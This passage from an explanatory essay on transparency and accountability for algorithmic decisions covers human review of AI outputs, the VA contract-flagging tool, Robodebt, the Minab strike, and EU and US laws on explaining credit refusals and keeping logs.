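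People may defer to human advice just as readily. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave people in the Netherlands a prediction and told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, gave the same result, though the recent childcare benefits scandal may have made them more suspicious of algorithms. A lender that replaces an expert's advice with a tool may not make its officers more deferential, but it can't count on them to catch most of the tool's mistakes.

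Suppose the lender's tool is wrong about 10% of applications and its officers correct a fifth of those mistakes, leaving 8% wrong. If the officers also overturn 2% of the correct outputs, they add another 1.8%, for a total of 9.8%. The lender could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every application, although the reviews had prevented almost no errors overall. It could discover this by occasionally giving officers an output it knows to be wrong, as long as it intercepts their decision before it reaches the applicant.

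Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system for finding growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so this isn't proof that the doctors lost skill. If they did lose skill, the centres also lost part of their ability to notice when the AI was wrong.

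The person who reviews an AI tool's decisions may still be blamed for its mistakes, even if they barely control it. Rystrøm and colleagues call such a person a "moral crumple zone", a term the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined by analogy with the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash. An organisation chart that names a reviewer can therefore make responsibility look clearer than it is.

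### Published code and unknown decision-makers

In 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a language model to review its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote the first version of the tool by his second day on the job. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel them, according to ProPublica (2025).

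Lavingia published a version of the code in late March. ProPublica also obtained the code and the flagged contracts from a source, and asked experts to examine them. The code showed that the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words, so it would have missed 90% of a 25,000-word contract.

The instructions exempted contracts that directly supported patient care, but didn't explain which other services a hospital needs or how to judge whether a price was reasonable. The model flagged internet access contracts and valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only $35,000.

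In one case, the model found none of the details it was searching for but still flagged the contract, on the grounds that nothing showed a link to essential care. ProPublica read the contract and found that it was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model's written reason at least showed that its answer had no basis, although such reasons may not reveal what produced an answer.

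Much less is known about what people did with the list. Lavingia said nobody cancelled a contract without human review, and the VA said its staff, including contracting experts, reviewed each decision several times. But employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff who wanted to save a contract sometimes had only a few hours to respond, and one email limited their justification to 255 characters. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, but couldn't establish how many it cancelled because of the tool.

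This case supports part of Kleinberg and colleagues' argument, since outsiders could examine the program in ways they couldn't examine the officials. Kleinberg and colleagues had hoped an algorithm would also make it clear when people overruled it, but that requires a record of each human decision, and the VA didn't publish one.

Publishing the code also led contractors to write to Lavingia to ask why they had lost contracts or how to keep them. Vredenburgh would call some of those questions informed self-advocacy, but officials often justify secrecy by citing the risk that people will exploit such information.

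### Reasons for secrecy

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) examines why organisations keep their decision tools secret. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who is supposed to act for others can pursue their own interests instead. Cofone and Strandburg argue that public bodies and some private companies make decisions on the public's behalf. Secrecy can help these organisations hide bias, waste or careless work, so outsiders shouldn't simply accept their reasons for it.

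One common reason for keeping a decision tool secret is that people would game it by making themselves look more eligible than they are. According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure creates a serious risk of this only if four conditions are met. The tool must use an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to measure, people must be able to change that stand-in, and changing it must be worthwhile for them. The change must also improve their result without making them more eligible.

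The lender's scorecard mostly fails these conditions. Applicants can't undo a missed payment, and someone who pays off debts to get a better score also becomes a safer borrower. A network that gave better scores to people who applied in the morning would be different, because applicants could change when they applied without becoming safer borrowers. But the public would have good reason to ask why a lender was using the time of day at all.

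Trade secrecy is the second reason. Its main purpose is to let a company recover what it spent on an invention before others copy it. This justification is weak when a government has already paid for a tool's development. Competitors can normally buy a product and take it apart, which limits how long a secret lasts. They can't do this with a lending model, because its results are spread over thousands of applicants and only the lender has them all. The secret may therefore last far longer than the company needs to recover its costs.

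Secrecy also makes the market worse at rewarding good tools. A hospital or city that can't judge a tool's quality, even after using it, may pay as much for a bad one as for a good one. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model before outside researchers showed how poorly it predicted sepsis.

The third reason given is that nobody could understand the model anyway. Cofone and Strandburg consider this excuse overstated. The organisation chose the model, and one that is easier to understand is often nearly as accurate. Even if nobody can understand a model, its operator can disclose its purpose, training data and error rates.

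A model's complexity is a weak excuse for withholding information needed for oversight. Journalists were able to measure how Rotterdam's model treated women and parents even though it contained 500 decision trees. The excuse is stronger when an applicant asks about a single refusal, because error rates and a description of the training data wouldn't explain that decision. Using an interpretable model instead can also reduce accuracy, and the loss isn't always small, as when an additive model is used in place of a more accurate tabular foundation model.

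Cofone and Strandburg propose that if a tool makes far more mistakes in one direction, or about one group, the organisation should have to justify the imbalance or disclose more. The lender has a motive to err towards refusing good borrowers, because a default costs it four times as much as a wrongful refusal, and it doesn't count the harm to the applicant.

But the lender can't calculate its full error rates without outcomes for the people it refused. The test works better where someone later checks both selected and unselected cases, as Amsterdam did before its pilot.

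### Robodebt: a simple rule that people couldn't see

Australia's Robodebt system spread people's yearly income evenly over the year. In Rystrøm and colleagues' typology, it would be a hand-coded system, the easiest type to understand. Its arithmetic was far simpler than Amsterdam's 15 curves, but the people who received debt notices had great difficulty finding out what it had done.

Government computers had averaged incomes before Robodebt. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the main legal objection was that Robodebt could use the average as the only evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The system in effect made people prove that they owed nothing, when the welfare agency Centrelink should have had to prove the debt.

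In April 2017, the acting ombudsman, Richard Glenn, found that problems with the usability and transparency of Centrelink's automated debt system had affected the quality of its decisions, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017). People struggled to get a clear explanation of why they owed money. Centrelink's letters at first left out the number of the helpline for such questions, according to The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system*.

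Robodebt's rule was already readable, so a more readable model would not have helped. The letters only needed to say that the agency had divided a yearly income by 26.

The government kept the scheme going until November 2019 despite heavy public criticism since 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The Royal Commission later found that people had colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis (IDM, *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). Cofone and Strandburg warn about this behaviour, which in this case didn't require a complicated algorithm.

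Robodebt also shows that old-fashioned rules are not always more transparent than trained models. Amsterdam's trained model was harder to understand than Robodebt's formula, but the city looked for the model's mistakes and stopped using it after a pilot of a few months. Australia took about three years after the first heavy criticism to stop relying on averages alone.

### The Minab strike

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. American forces were using Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help select targets. It helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

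That is one target every 86 seconds. Several teams working at once would have had longer for each, so we can't tell from this figure how carefully anyone checked the school. But at that rate, a claim that targets were "reviewed" needs a number to support it, such as the minutes spent on each target or the share of proposals that officers rejected.

The AI's role in the strike is disputed. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

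Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, media reports say the US government used Anthropic's technology in its operations in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, The Next Web reported.

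If so, even full openness from Anthropic about Claude's training data and test results would not show whether anyone used the model to select the school. To find that out, investigators would need the intelligence that went into Maven for this target, the software's recommendations, and the name of whoever approved the target. The military or its contractors would hold any such records.

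## What must be recorded and explained by law?

Investigators can find out who approved a target, or why a lender refused an applicant, only if somebody kept the records and has to hand them over. These European and American rules matter most to the refused applicant in December 2026:

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | In force? | What a black box makes hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain an automated decision (EU, GDPR Article 15) | Lender or credit agency, to the applicant | Yes | Describing in plain words what the model really did |
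| Explain AI's part in a decision (EU, AI Act Article 86) | Lender, to the applicant | Unclear | Separating the tool's influence from the loan officer's |
| Give the main reasons for a refusal (US, Regulation B) | Lender, to the applicant | Yes | Choosing the main reasons when features interact |
| Log and document high-risk systems (EU, AI Act Articles 12 and 13) | Developer, to the system's users and to regulators | From 2 December 2027 | Knowing which records would explain a result |
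| Document and test models (US bank guidance) | Large banks, mainly to themselves | Issued, but not binding | Testing a supplier's model without its code or data |

### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person has explicitly agreed. Under Article 15, the person can then ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

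Credit agencies could once easily avoid explaining their scores in full. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, identified as OQ, after the credit agency Schufa gave it negative information about her. When she asked for an explanation, Schufa told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not Schufa, made the decisions.

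The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that last argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant would get no explanation from either company, because Schufa wouldn't owe one and the bank generally wouldn't have the information.

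The ruling doesn't set a numerical threshold for "strongly". A lender whose officers approve 2% of applicants with bad scores clearly relies on the score, but one whose officers approve 40% might not. An applicant who wants to argue that a lender relies strongly on the score needs the lender's records of how often its officers override it.

### A formula is not an explanation

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a woman identified as CK a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her creditworthiness too low. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". A court in Vienna later noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit, which contradicted the rating that led to the refusal.

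The Vienna court's expert thought the woman who had been scored needed her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges within which that value would be the same. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result. But it held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because an ordinary person couldn't understand them. The company must describe in plain language the procedure and principles it actually applied, and it can't use the model's complexity as an excuse. The court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result.

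A lender could comply by giving a refused applicant a counterfactual explanation, which it can check by running its model again. It could tell the applicant that it used their debts, income and a missed payment, and that without the missed payment their estimated risk would have been 14% instead of 29%. A list of SHAP shares would be a riskier way to comply because it doesn't show what would have changed the decision.

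The words "actually applied" mean that an unfaithful explanation breaks the law, however clear it is. Applicants usually can't tell that an explanation is unfaithful, but a court or data protection authority may be able to. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the court or authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. A credit agency may still be able to keep its formula from applicants, as Schufa did in 2014, but a court or authority now makes that decision.

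### When a loan officer makes the final decision

If the lender's officers actually weigh each case and the software only advises them, the decision may fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* is meant to cover such cases too. It applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

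It is unclear whether an applicant can use this right yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its rules. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so on a literal reading it already applies.

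But the article concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. The counterargument is that the Act already lists credit scoring by name, so it can be recognised as high-risk without the postponed rules.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

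For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whatever technology they use. According to Cohen's *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, they must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The letter must include either specific reasons or notice that the applicant has 60 days to ask for them. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. It must name the factors it actually considered, though official commentary advises that listing more than four probably won't help.

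A letter can meet this standard and still explain little. It may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. That omission is harmless when everyone can guess how the factor affected the decision, but in the lender's small neural network, a missed payment raised the estimated risk for some applicants and lowered it for others.

Even with a readable scorecard, the main reason for a refusal depends on whom the applicant is compared with. The commentary accepts two methods of choosing reasons, comparing the applicant either with the average of all applicants or with people who only just passed. The table applies both methods to the refused applicant, using invented averages. Each number in the last two columns shows how much a feature raises the applicant's log-odds of default relative to the comparison group.

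| Feature | Applicant | All applicants | Just accepted | Against all applicants | Against just accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 45 | 30 | 35 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | +0.72 | +0.27 |
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 56 | 25 | +0.52 | −0.10 |

Under the first method, the missed payment is the main reason, and income also counts against the applicant. Under the second, debts are the main reason and income is not listed. Both letters would be lawful and accurate, but they would suggest different things for the applicant to fix. With a black box, the lender must also choose how to divide an effect between two features when it arises only if they occur together.

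The CFPB used to explain what this meant for complex models. A note on its archived page *Innovation spotlight* stated that lenders may not use technology for which they can't give accurate reasons, and referred readers to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) on complex algorithms. In 2023 the CFPB added that lenders often couldn't rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023).

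The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (Morgan Lewis, *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*). The underlying regulation still requires specific and accurate reasons, but lenders no longer have the CFPB's official interpretation of how it applies to black-box models. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) describes a new "Circular 2026-03" with much the same message. This may be an error for the withdrawn 2022-03, so lenders shouldn't rely on it.

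Another change makes outcome tests less useful to applicants. On 21 July 2026, Regulation B stopped recognising claims based only on a policy's unequal effects, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026). A gap of five percentage points between men's and women's approval rates therefore no longer proves a violation of the regulation. Two organisations sued in October to overturn the change. Neutral criteria can still be unlawful if a lender deliberately uses them as stand-ins for a protected trait, as the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains. The applicant needs evidence of intent, which is hard to find in a network's weights and more likely to be in the lender's emails and design documents.

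### Records that developers and banks must keep

Article 12 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to build automatic event logging into high-risk systems. The logs must make the system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. Article 13 requires instructions that help users interpret the output, understand its limits and collect the logs. A lender that trains its own network is both developer and user.

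For credit assessment, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that launches its network in November 2027 might avoid the logging rules for years. If it retrains the network every month, a court may have to decide whether the new weights count as a significant design change.

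The logs may also contain too little detail or be deleted too soon to help. Article 12 specifies what logs must contain at a minimum only for systems that identify people remotely, such as by face recognition. Developers of other systems have more freedom to decide what to record. The Act requires organisations to keep logs for at least six months, so unless another law sets a longer period, the log could already be deleted when an applicant complains a year after the decision.

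On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The old version called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked. The new one, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), has only a short passage recommending documentation to help with continuity and repairs. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

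The new guidance covers conventional statistical models and machine learning but not generative AI or AI agents. If a bank replaces its scorecard with a language model, its decisions become harder to trace and the guidance no longer covers the model. The guidance lets the bank choose suitable controls. In November, the advocacy group Better Markets criticised separate AI guidance from one of the three regulators, the OCC, for ignoring the risks of algorithms denying credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

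### What the refused applicant could get

The table compares what the applicant could demand in December 2026 from an American lender and from a European lender whose software decides alone. The American column also reflects the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers decisions based on credit reports.

| The applicant asks for | European lender | American lender |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons | Yes, in plain language | Yes, the main ones |
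| The data about them | Yes | A copy of their credit report, if the lender used one |
| A change that would have reversed the refusal | Often, as part of the explanation | No |
| Review by a person | Yes, if the lender relies on a contract or consent | No |
| The formula | Not normally | No |
| The system's full logs | No | No |

The second row may matter more than the first. Suppose the income field was blank and a program filled in zero, which raised the estimated risk to 43%. A letter to an American applicant could correctly give income as the main reason, and the applicant would assume they earned too little. A European applicant who asked for the data would see the zero and could have it corrected.

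Colorado will soon go further than federal law. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection.

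### A secret score in a criminal sentence

American courts have also had to decide what the state must tell defendants about risk scores used at sentencing. In State v. Loomis (2016), a Wisconsin judge had cited a high COMPAS risk score when sending Eric Loomis to prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's scientific basis because its developer kept the method secret.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. It allowed courts to keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports containing a score to include a warning to judges that the weighting was secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that studies had questioned its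 treatment of minority offenders.

Checking the inputs would have revealed a wrong date of birth, but not a faulty weight in the model. Similarly, a judge who reads the warnings learns to be cautious, but not whether the score is too high or too low, or by how much. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

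Later courts have been less willing to accept secrecy. In the Houston case, a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go ahead because they couldn't verify their scores. In State v. Pickett (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave a murder defendant's experts access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that had linked him to DNA evidence, on condition that they keep the code confidential. Neither ruling binds Wisconsin courts or concerned a sentencing score, so Loomis still stands there.

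### The duty and the evidence in different hands

In November 2026, Piernot and Ana Jankov argued in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that EU law is getting better at settling who must explain a decision. But the organisation with that duty often doesn't hold the evidence it needs, so even a lender that wants to obey the law may be unable to.

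A decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people, often controlled by several companies. A lender's software may log what it sends to an AI service and what comes back, but it often doesn't log the model version, the instructions, the retrieved documents, the cut-off or any later processing that shaped the result.

The Schufa ruling closes part of this gap by making the credit agency responsible for its own score. It may not help when a lender rents a language model, because the host supplies a general tool, not a finished judgement about the applicant. The lender would then have to explain a decision by a model whose weights it never had and which the host may since have replaced. Under the American guidance, banks should still understand and test a supplier's product even if they don't receive its code, data or methodology.

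A lender can reduce the problem by negotiating a contract that requires the host to report every version change, keep old versions available for a set period and cooperate if an applicant complains. A small lender that can't get such terms may have to run a model with public weights instead.

### The case against detailed disclosure

Operators object that detailed disclosure is expensive, exposes trade secrets and helps people game the system. The trade-secret objection has some mathematical support. The lender's scorecard contains four numbers. If the lender gave every applicant their three feature values and exact risk, four applicants with suitably different values could compare letters and solve for the formula. A network with 12,301 weights would be far harder to reconstruct. Exact explanations therefore reveal the most about the models that are easiest to explain, which could give lenders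 a reason to prefer black boxes.

The lender can limit what its rejection letters reveal about its model by leaving out the applicant's exact risk and giving only a change that would have led to approval. Someone with enough of these letters could work out the cut-off, but not how risky the lender thinks each applicant is. Schufa's decision to publish a scorecard also suggests that secrecy matters less to a credit agency than the industry once argued.

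Gaming is a smaller worry for the scorecard, since applicants who pay off debts to improve their score also become safer borrowers.

The work of keeping and explaining records depends on what the law demands. TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of code, which would take a full-time reader more than eight years at ten lines an hour. Most loan applicants need much less information than that. If the features, model version, risk and cut-off for one application take up 500 bytes, a lender with 100,000 applicants a year needs 50 megabytes to store a year's records. Keeping the documents and written reasons behind a language model's decisions would take far more space and create a larger store of private information. The GDPR also forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it, so a lender has to justify how long it keeps its records, even useful ones.

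The European compromise, under which a court or authority examines the trade secrets, resolves much of the objection about disclosing them, but it can be slow. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give CK a proper explanation or an adequate reason for withholding one. She was still trying to have that ruling enforced more than five years later, when the CJEU clarified what explanation the company had to give her.
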